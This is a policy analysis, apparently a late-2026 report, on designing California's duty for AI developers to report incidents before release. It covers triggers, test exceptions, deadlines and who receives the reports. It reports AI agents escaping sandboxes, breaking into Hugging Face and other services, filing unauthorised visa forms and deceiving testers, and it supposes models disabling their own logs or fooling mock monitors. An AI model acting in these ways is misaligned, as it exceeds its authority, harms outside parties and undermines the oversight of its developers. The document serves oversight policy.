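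Drug trials offer evidence about public disclosure. Since 2007, US law has required companies to publish the designs and results of many trials, including failed ones. Hsu, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Information Disclosure and Peer Innovation*, found that companies then became about 5% more likely to suspend a drug project and started fewer new ones. Both effects were stronger for diseases on which university researchers had published little before the law. After a stricter rule followed in 2017, the share of unsuccessful mid-stage trials with reported results rose from 60% to 75%, but the median trial length also rose, from about 700 days to 900, according to Cunningham, Ederer and colleagues in *Disclosure and the Pace of Drug Development*.

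Companies dropped projects mainly because they could read about their rivals' failures, and they slowed down to wait for news of more. A confidential report to a government wouldn't give rivals that information. The drug evidence is therefore a stronger argument against giving rivals technical details than against reporting itself. It also suggests a drawback of sharing safety findings among AI developers, since one company might put off a test in the hope that another will run it first.

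Disclosure also had consequences that companies would want to avoid. *Consequences of Disclosing Clinical Trial Results* found more complaints and product recalls at affected companies after the 2007 law, so R can be substantial. But if the recalled products were dangerous, patients benefited from the recalls. Hsu and colleagues found fewer serious adverse events among patients after the law. A legislature shouldn't try to reduce R to zero, because part of it is the pressure that makes a company fix its product.

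Many of those running clinical trials did not comply with the 2007 law. *Compliance with results reporting at ClinicalTrials.gov* identified 13,327 trials that probably fell under it and found that only 13.4% had reported results within the required year. Bommasani and colleagues cite similar evidence of low compliance with a duty to report bad reactions to vaccines. A company that expects no enforcement has little reason to test less, but the government also learns little from that company.

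Even where testing is compulsory, the people who do it can influence the results. American water suppliers must test their water, and Baker, Bennear and Olmstead (2022) estimate that disclosure rules cut violations by around 33%. Some of that drop may come from how suppliers test rather than from cleaner water. *Sampling out*, a study of more than 500 water systems in Massachusetts, found that some took extra samples to avoid a violation, since clean samples can offset a contaminated one. An AI developer that had to report its incident rate could similarly lower it by running thousands of easy tests.

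Some organizations that monitor themselves choose when to measure. Local governments in the US run many of the monitors that check their own air. *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring* (Mu, Rubin and Zou, 2021) found that one monitor in Jersey City took 33% fewer samples on days when officials had forecast bad air. It tested more than 1,300 monitors and found clusters with a similar pattern in 14 metropolitan areas. AI developers could similarly reduce monitoring during the runs most likely to go wrong.

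A rule can also burden companies whose tests find nothing. Quality Assurance Magazine's *The Perplexing Challenge of Lm Control* describes an American policy under which food companies that tested certain surfaces for listeria, a dangerous bacterium, had to hold their products until the result arrived. The article calls this a disincentive to test but doesn't measure the effect. A rule that halted internal use of a model during every suspected incident might discourage testing in the same way.

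AI developers have strong commercial reasons to test their models, so a duty to report is unlikely to make them stop. The experience with water and air suggests the more likely danger is that they will test and monitor selectively.

### Ways to reduce the disincentive

*Minimum testing duties.* Arnold and Llerena argue that a reporting duty need not discourage assessments if the law also sets minimum requirements for them. The penalty in the worked example serves this purpose. But officials must know what to require. Polinsky and Shavell note that US rules make bicycle manufacturers test brakes for a 150-pound rider but not for a heavier one. A list of compulsory AI tests would go out of date much faster than a brake standard. It may be easier to require developers to monitor all their test runs and search the records, because officials wouldn't have to predict which dangers will matter.

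*Confidentiality.* In the worked example, confidentiality cuts R from 40 to 15 and makes the test worthwhile again. It protects a developer from bad publicity and from rivals, but not from officials who can sue. In Illinois, for example, incident reports will be exempt from public records law but will also go to the attorney general, whom developers may be especially reluctant to alert.

*Aggregated reports.* Arnold and Llerena suggest letting companies anonymise and combine their reports, so that governments get the information without punishing a company for finding a problem. *Deviant Machines* argues that a good reporting system would count the incidents that developers contained as well as the failures. This would be fairer to a developer that catches most problems early. But with so few frontier developers, an official could often guess which company sent an anonymous report. Aggregation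 also suits minor events better than break-ins, because a quarterly total would arrive too late to warn anyone whose systems a model had entered.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insurance for AI, warns that companies bury the findings of their investigations to avoid creating evidence of negligence, and says there is evidence of this in cyber insurance. A legislature could bar plaintiffs from using an incident report as proof of fault but still let them prove the same facts from logs and witnesses. Companies could then report candidly with less legal risk, and could still be held liable for the harm.

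Wider protection is harder to justify. The environmental laws do not seem to have led to more audits, and Khanna and Widyawati found that laws keeping audits secret were associated with worse compliance with air pollution rules.

The EPA preferred to combine leniency with inspections. Under a 1995 policy, it waived most penalties if a company found a violation itself, disclosed it promptly and corrected it. Repeat violations and serious harm did not qualify. In 1996 one of its regional offices wrote to 22 steel mills, offering them reduced penalties under the policy and telling them that inspectors would visit mills the following year. According to Stoner and Miller, 12 of the 22 disclosed violations. This is the agency's own account, and there was no comparison group, but the result fits the formula, because leniency lowers R while the threat of inspection makes it riskier not to look. Emergent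 says US officials discussed temporary relief from liability in November. That would supply only the leniency, though auditors under the White House Accord might add some of the pressure.

### The industry's position and the other objections

The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) is the fullest statement of the industry's concerns. The forum published the brief on May 12, two months before the attack on Hugging Face. The forum does not oppose mandatory reports, but it wants precise triggers for them. The brief distinguishes these reports from voluntary information sharing, in which companies and governments regularly exchange findings, and from the work of containing an incident.

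One argument against a duty to report is that it could produce too many reports. The Frontier Model Forum warns that broad definitions would make serious incidents hard to find among trivial ones, and the FDA's experience with uninformative drug reports supports this. AI incidents could produce similar volumes of reports if sandbox escapes are as common as many researchers suspect. A small state office that couldn't read a thousand detailed accounts could still use a table that counts them. Arnold and Llerena similarly argue that a law can cover more kinds of events if each report is short, and should keep more demanding disclosures to narrow categories.

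The summer's events also give some reason to doubt the voluntary channels that the forum prefers for near misses. The forum says its members' agreement to share information has led to concrete safety improvements, but its brief gives no examples. Anthropic also doesn't seem to have learned through the agreement what OpenAI staff saw in May, though the agreement may not cover sandbox escapes.

The Frontier Model Forum also fears that companies will share less with one another if sharing can trigger a duty to report. A legislature can largely avoid this by having the incident itself trigger the duty, whether or not the company has told anyone else about it. Companies might still hesitate to share, because a message to a rival is also a record of what they knew and when.

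Security is a more serious concern, because an agency that collected sensitive details from every developer would attract hackers. Officials can reduce the danger by asking for little technical detail at first and examining the rest on the company's premises. Federal cybersecurity officials already handle sensitive reports of this kind. State offices may have less experience, and sending the same information to three of them creates more places where it could be stolen.

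Trade secrets are a weak objection to the reports that California now requires, which are so brief that a rival would learn almost nothing from them. But Arnold and Llerena want officials to learn much more, including how the sandbox worked, what instructions and incentives the model had, and how its safeguards differed from those on public models. Those details would make a report far more useful, but also far more valuable to competitors. The drug evidence shows that companies change their plans when they can read a rival's results, so the concern is reasonable, but it is mainly a reason to keep the details confidential.

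Reporting could also distract staff who are trying to stop an attack. The Frontier Model Forum argues that some deadlines assume a company has already found the root cause, and that this leads to unreliable reports or unrealistic demands. For example, OpenAI later had to correct several parts of its first statement about Hugging Face. Arnold and Llerena propose a simple notice first, with a full report once the company has dealt with the incident. A notice of a few sentences shouldn't slow anyone down much. Arnold and Llerena also think that many incidents, including the Hugging Face break-in, may allow more relaxed deadlines. That is debatable, because OpenAI's agents had also entered accounts on four other services, whose owners needed a prompt warning.

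The last objection is that developers can't comply consistently with a duty they don't understand. The Frontier Model Forum wants definitions tied to "concrete thresholds or harm categories" and written with advice from the companies that must follow them. Thresholds like those in California's law, which count deaths or dollars, are easy to apply, but they usually trigger a report only after the damage is done. A trigger can also be precise without measuring harm, such as a model entering a computer outside its test environment.

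Regulators could refine the definitions as they learn more. PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* describes a bill by Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, that would require developers to report dangerous activity within seven days of discovering it. The Commerce Department would set the reporting thresholds in consultation with developers and other experts. Developers know best what a failure looks like in their own systems, but they would benefit if the thresholds excluded most failures.

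## How could a duty to report pre-release incidents be designed?

Every reporting duty needs a trigger, the kind of event that obliges a developer to report. Current state laws mostly use harm as the trigger. A legislature could instead require a report when a model crosses a boundary, when a safeguard fails, or when an event would change a government's view of the risk. It would also have to decide how to treat planned tests, how much to ask for at first, who receives the reports and who can update the rule. California may face these choices soon, because its governor, its governor-elect and OpenAI have all called for a stronger law since August.

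### Four triggers applied to five events

| Event before release | Harm done | Boundary crossed | Safeguard failed | Changes a government's view of the risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's models break into Hugging Face | Only if modest damage to property or data counts | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A model files real visa applications | No | Depends on the wording | Only if a safeguard was in place | Perhaps the first time |
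| A contractor steals the weights and nobody is hurt | Only if loss of property counts | Only if the rule covers people as well as models | Yes | Yes |
| A model deceives its developer in a test built to elicit deception | No | No | Not if it defeats only a mock safeguard | Only if the result is surprising |
| A model leaves its sandbox with no outside effect | No | Yes | Yes | Probably, if the sandbox was well built |

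A duty based on harm clearly covers none of these events. It produces few needless reports, since officials will nearly always want to know that a model has hurt someone. But Arnold and Llerena object that if developers must report only deaths and enormous losses, officials will learn little they wouldn't have heard anyway. A legislature could lower the threshold to any financial loss, which would cover the Hugging Face break-in. That threshold would also cover a test agent that runs up a $30 bill on a stranger's cloud account, and would still exclude a dangerous escape that a technician stopped in time.

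A trigger based on crossing a boundary is easier to check. An engineer can see from a network log whether a model connected to a computer outside its sandbox, without estimating the damage or guessing what the model was trying to do. In OpenAI's case, this trigger would have applied by late May, when a team saw agents on the internet without permission, about six weeks before the main attack.

Whether a reporting duty covers the visa case depends on its wording. Anyone may open the State Department's website, so the model did not enter a computer without permission, but nobody had authorised it to submit a real form. A rule about unauthorised *access* would therefore leave the case out. A rule about unauthorised *actions* on outside systems would cover it, along with an agent that posts a stray comment on a forum.

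A reporting duty that applies only when a model crosses a boundary has two gaps. The first is that developers set most of the boundaries themselves, so a company that gives its agents open internet access and few instructions would have few crossings to report. A law could set a default boundary, such as a ban on accessing any computer that the developer neither owns nor has permission to test. The second gap, which is harder to close, is that the duty doesn't cover harmful actions a model has permission to take. A model that switches off its own logs may already have the permissions it needs, and agents in ordinary internal use often have wide permissions.

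The number of reports also depends on where the law draws the boundary. Suppose a developer's agents leave their sandboxes 300 times in three months, reach someone else's computer in 12 of those cases and do damage in one. A duty to report only damage would produce one report, a duty to report any access to someone else's computer would produce 12, and a duty to report every departure from the sandbox would produce 300. The state could ask for separate reports on the 12 cases and a table with the number of other cases, here 288.

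A duty to report failed safeguards would cover stolen weights whether a person or a model took them. But developers use several layers of safeguards because each one sometimes fails. If a classifier misses a harmful request and another blocks the reply, the system has worked. Counting every failure would also penalise careful companies, since developers with more safeguards would have more failures to report, while a developer with none would have nothing to report. SB 1047 covered only "critical" failures, which left room for argument. A clearer rule would require a report when no other safeguard stopped the model, or when the developer learned of the failure from an outsider.

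This trigger also works poorly when safeguards are missing. After a break-in like those in Anthropic's misconfigured tests, a developer could argue that no safeguard failed, because no working safeguard was in place.

Arnold and Llerena would instead require reports of the information most likely to change governments' understanding of the risks. They suggest three candidates: unexpected events, signs of advanced ability in dangerous fields such as biology and hacking, and failures of safety or security. Loss of control or deception would be enough to require a report, but neither would be necessary. Of the four triggers, only theirs could cover a result from a test designed to elicit deception.

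As a legal test, however, it is as circular as the present definition. A company would have to judge what an incident implies about risk before anyone has investigated it, and guess what officials already believe. In early July, OpenAI's leaders did not see why the messages between their agents mattered, so they could hardly have predicted that a government would care. A company that wanted to avoid reporting could also claim that nothing had surprised it.

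The idea works better as a guide for the people who write the list of reportable events. They would still need to ask for counts, because events become less surprising as they recur. Officials would learn little from a tenth similar escape by itself, but a great deal from a rise from ten escapes a month to a hundred.

A legislature can also combine triggers. It could require reports of two events that staff can observe (unauthorised action on an outside system and unauthorised copying of weights) and use harm only to set the reporting deadline. Developers would then report the Hugging Face break-in, the visa applications and the theft individually. They would include the harmless sandbox escape in a quarterly count and the deception result in the periodic risk summary.

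### Wording an exception for tests

A broad trigger needs an exception for planned tests, or developers would have to report every test that succeeds in making a model misbehave. SB 53 defines its exception by the purpose of the test, which leaves doubt about a model that goes further than its testers intended. A law could look instead at what the developer planned and which systems the model affected. For example:

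> A developer need not report behaviour that a test was meant to produce, according to a plan written beforehand, if the behaviour affected only systems that the plan names and whose owners agreed to the test.

This wording could be applied without working out what the model intended. It would exempt a model that tricks a mock monitoring system but not one that disables the company's real monitoring, because the plan named only the mock system. The Hugging Face break-in would be reportable no matter how broadly OpenAI described the purpose of its test, since Hugging Face had not agreed to take part. Break-ins that followed a misconfigured test would also be reportable.

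A developer might try to stretch the exception with a vague plan, such as one that lets the agent "use the internet". Requiring consent limits this, because no company can get permission from the owner of every website. But some tests need live access, and reading a public web page harms nobody. The law could allow ordinary reading without consent and require consent for anything that changes data or bypasses an access control. Submitting a visa form changes data, so the developer would have to report it if the agent did so without consent.

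The exception would apply only to incident reports. If an unreleased model deceived its testers in 60 of 100 staged trials, officials should probably hear about it, and the finding may matter more than many incidents. A periodic summary suits it better than an incident report because the developer can explain how it ran the trials and how earlier models performed.

The written plan would add some paperwork, but one plan could cover a family of similar tests. The developer would only have to keep it, with proof of its date, in case officials asked for it.

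### A short notice, then a full report

An early report is useful to someone who can still act, but a full report requires an investigation that may take weeks. Arnold and Llerena propose a short first notice, which leaves time for a full report to follow. Officials could ask for that full report before the incident is over.

A notice can be useful even when the company understands very little. A developer that found what OpenAI's investigators found on July 5 might have written:

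> On July 5 we found signs that someone had gained administrator-level control of an internal service that our test agents use. We do not know whether an agent or a person did this. We have taken the service offline and stopped the tests. We know of no effect outside the company, but we have not finished checking.

An official who read this could have asked when OpenAI would restart its tests and how it would know that the fixes had worked. The fixes failed a day after the tests restarted.

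The law would have to specify whose knowledge of an incident starts the reporting deadline. If only senior leaders count, the deadline might not start until weeks after engineers have seen the problem. But counting every employee could put the company in breach over one overlooked message. A reasonable compromise is to count anyone whose job is to run, monitor or secure the model. Companies would then need to train those staff to pass on what they see. Companies would probably also send more false alarms, but a false alarm creates little work if the notice is only a few sentences long.

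For the full report, Arnold and Llerena suggest questions that go well beyond the date and short description that California requires:

- Had staff seen similar incidents before?
- How long did the company take to detect the breach and then to stop it?
- When did it warn the people affected?
- Is any of the harm still going on?
- When will the company restart testing, and with what new safeguards?
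- What does it still not know?

The question about similar incidents would have been the most revealing in OpenAI's case.

A full report also needs a final deadline, or a company could delay it by keeping its investigation open. OpenAI published its technical report 37 days after it linked its models to the attack, so a limit of 60 days would have been realistic even for an unusually complicated case. The law should also protect companies from punishment for honest mistakes in the first notice, because early accounts are often wrong.

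### Who should receive the reports?

California's legislators changed which office would receive incident reports while they were writing SB 53. The July 2025 version would have sent them to the attorney general, according to a California Assembly analysis, but the later text sends them to the Office of Emergency Services. An emergency office has staff on call, and developers may be franker with it because it has no obvious interest in suing them. An attorney general has investigators and can compel answers. In Illinois, reports will go to both kinds of office, so a developer there can't report an incident to one without informing the other.

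Neither is likely to have many people who can judge whether an escape reveals a new ability. Arnold and Llerena argue that states often lack the resources, expertise and political legitimacy to handle national security threats, on which the federal government will usually lead. They find it confusing that some state laws restrict officials from sharing what they learn about internal use. A state could solve part of the problem by forwarding each notice to federal testers, but federal officials have not decided which agency handles these incidents.

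Governments could also share reports with each other. Arnold and Llerena point to Article 78(5) of the EU AI Act, which allows European authorities to exchange information with other countries under confidentiality agreements. A report that OpenAI sent to the EU could then reach American officials even if no American law required OpenAI to report. Arnold and Llerena also recommend Britain's AI Security Institute as a source of expertise for American policymakers.

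Governments should share some of the information they receive. Arnold and Llerena want officials to be able to warn companies exposed to the same danger. JFrog could repair its software once OpenAI had told it about the flaw, but other companies using the software might have wanted to know that AI agents were already exploiting the flaw. A government could pass on such a warning without naming the developer or describing its model.

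### Who may change the rule?

Any list of reportable events will become outdated. Arnold and Llerena expect some kinds of event to matter less once people understand them, and new kinds to take their place. They therefore want an agency to have "narrowly scoped" power to refine the rules on incidents and on the use of unreleased models. They would also give officials investigative powers, because nobody can list in advance every detail that will matter in a serious incident.

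According to the California Assembly analysis, the July 2025 version of SB 53 would have let the attorney general update the definition of a "large developer" by rule. The final law left such changes to the legislature. Neither version seems to have let an agency add a new kind of incident, a power that would have mattered more in July 2026.

One argument for keeping that power with legislators is that developers need to know in advance what they must report. An agency that can redefine an incident at will could turn a modest duty into a heavy one. Developers could raise the same objection to New York's broadly worded power.

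A legislature could reduce this risk by setting the list's purpose in law and letting the agency change individual entries. For example, it might let the agency add any kind of event in which a model acts outside its developer's authority, with each addition expiring after a year unless legislators confirm it. An agency with that power in July 2026 could have added escapes from tests to the list within weeks. The agency could also remove an entry that had produced hundreds of useless reports.

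### OpenAI's proposal

OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, but on August 21, 2026, its global affairs team called for a stronger version. The company wants the law to require monitoring of new models during training and evaluation for potentially serious incidents, such as a model breaking into a computer system or reading confidential information (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). It also wants stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development.

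A duty to monitor would shorten the time before a developer notices an incident, which a better trigger can't do. It would also make it harder for a company to avoid reports by not looking for incidents.

Requiring monitoring alone would not ensure that the government learns of incidents. If California did so and left its definition of a critical safety incident unchanged, a developer might have to detect a break-in like the one at Hugging Face but have no duty to report it. The proposal therefore also needs to broaden the range of incidents that developers must report.

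The main objection concerns competition. Darren Kimura, chief executive of AI Squared, which specialises in AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that such rules would put more costs on smaller developers and could become a "moat" around established companies, though he accepts that the protections may be necessary even if they help OpenAI. OpenAI also warned in a 2025 letter to Newsom that early-stage teams often can't absorb costs that large firms can. It says that better security for training and testing has required "substantial engineering work" and a lot of computing power, and has delayed its research.

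The objection is weak for incident notices and stronger for monitoring. Reaching SB 53's computing threshold would take about 69 million chip-hours if each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second. At an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour, the training run would cost nearly $140 million. A company with that budget can afford the staff time to write a short notice if its model escapes. Continuous monitoring and stronger security cost far more, and a young company might have to spend a larger share of its budget on them than OpenAI does.

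The balance would change if California lowered the computing threshold. *California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025) acknowledges in its findings that models from smaller companies may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation. One of Anthropic's break-ins involved a model below the threshold. Legislators could extend the short notice requirement to such models and leave the expensive monitoring duties with the largest developers.

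### Newsom's order and the November report

On September 18, Newsom ordered two state agencies to recommend changes to the law by November 16, including ways to require outside evaluation of AI companies and independent checks of their safety frameworks. He also asked how to expand the list of incidents that companies must report to include "a range of loss-of-control incidents", such as the summer's hacks, according to Kuang (2026), *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*. He asked experts to consider a way to shut AI models down, but the order did not itself require companies to build one (CBS News, 2026, *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*).

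"Loss of control" is an awkward basis for a wider duty. Arnold and Llerena warn that the term is hard to define and arguably doesn't fit the Hugging Face case. A developer could say it never lost control of agents it could switch off, even though it didn't know for days what they were doing. The term would also exclude the theft of weights by a contractor, because no model misbehaves. If legislators use the term, they will need to define it by something observable, such as a model acting on a system that its developer had not authorised it to use.

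Outside the administration, *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace on November 10, offered advice on carrying out SB 53 and similar laws. It describes an "evidence dilemma": governments that regulate AI too early may lock in bad policies, while those that wait may leave the public exposed. It argues that SB 53 eases the dilemma by producing evidence for later laws. If that is the law's purpose, a reporting trigger based on harm serves it badly, because evidence about the most dangerous failures arrives only after someone is hurt.

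Singer and colleagues call SB 53 a critical first step and say that California must ensure the government receives "sufficient information on serious incidents". They also list the triage of incident information among the early choices that will shape how the state manages risk. Triage becomes more important as more kinds of incidents must be reported. An office that receives 12 notices in three months can read each one carefully, but one that receives 300 needs a way to find the urgent ones, such as a notice about agents that are still inside another company's servers.

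Three contributors have changed jobs since finishing their work on the report. One writer now works at Cal OES, which receives California's incident reports, another works at Anthropic, and a member of the advisory group has joined OpenAI.

California's Government Operations Agency published an 85-page report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, on November 18, after consulting Cal OES and four outside experts, including Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Rob Reich of Stanford. The report recommends wider incident reporting, state safety standards, and independent testing at every stage from training to deployment, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Companies would need verified plans for containing and shutting down their models. The state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency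 and cap the use of AI to design its successors.

California's deadline for reporting most incidents would drop from 15 days to 48 hours under a proposal described in Newsweek's *Gavin Newsom wants California to have power to shut down "rogue" AI* (2026). Companies would still have 24 hours to report an imminent catastrophic risk. The 48-hour deadline would be shorter than the 72-hour standard in New York and Illinois. If the 48 hours had started on July 20, when OpenAI linked its models to the Hugging Face attack, they would have ended a day after OpenAI told the public. If they had started on July 5, they would have ended on July 7, the day OpenAI restarted its cyber tests. The shorter deadline therefore helps mainly if early warnings trigger the duty to report, and companies could meet it reliably only if the first notice were short.

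For pre-release incidents, the shutdown power may matter more than the reporting deadline, because Cal OES can't currently stop a test. Newsweek describes the proposal as several layers of intervention, not a single off switch. Officials would need good information before issuing an order, since one based on a mistaken first notice could needlessly halt useful work.

Independent testing during training and development could also reveal incidents without relying on the developer to find them. California passed two laws in 2026 that set standards for outside evaluators and auditors but did not require companies to use them, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Orders California Agencies to Develop New AI Safety Plans* (2026). The November report would make such oversight compulsory.

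Safety advocates welcomed the report. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, which published Arnold and Llerena's proposal, called the report "excellent", and AVERI, a nonprofit that works on AI auditing, urged Newsom to act on it at once. These comments come from Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026), which relied on two releases from the governor's office and quotes no critics, so they are a poor guide to how much opposition a bill would meet.

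### Bills and an executive order in December

The wider reporting duty still depends on the legislature, because an executive order can't change SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident. Newsom, who leaves office in January, said on December 1 that he would issue another executive order the following week, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Plans Executive Order to Fast-Track AI Safety Laws* (2026). The order would let agencies start preparing for AI laws that he thinks could pass within months.

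Newsom said four lawmakers have drafted bills based on the November report, but he did not name them. Lost Coast Outpost identifies two senators with related proposals. Josh Becker wants to regulate the pace of AI development, and Jerry McNerney has proposed safety standards and mandatory evaluations. As described, neither proposal deals mainly with incident reporting. The legislature will also be without Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53 and won a seat in Congress in November, according to The Information's *California Sends AI Safety Lawmaker to Congress*.

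At an October hearing, California lawmakers questioned AI company executives and called for a "comprehensive" set of safeguards, according to Leathley's *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations* (2026). Newsom would prefer a special session so that new laws could take effect sooner. In late November he said he needed "a partner" in the legislature, and its leaders had not publicly committed to a session, according to Focal News' *Newsom Weighs Special Session on AI Safety* (2026).

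A new legislature takes office on December 7, which makes it more likely that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra will make the decision. He has called the November report a starting point and promised to move quickly on standards, verification, shutdown authority and "full incident reporting", though that phrase could describe any of the four triggers. A bill passed in 2027 would normally take effect in January 2028, unless it passed in a special session or included an urgency clause, which needs a two-thirds vote.
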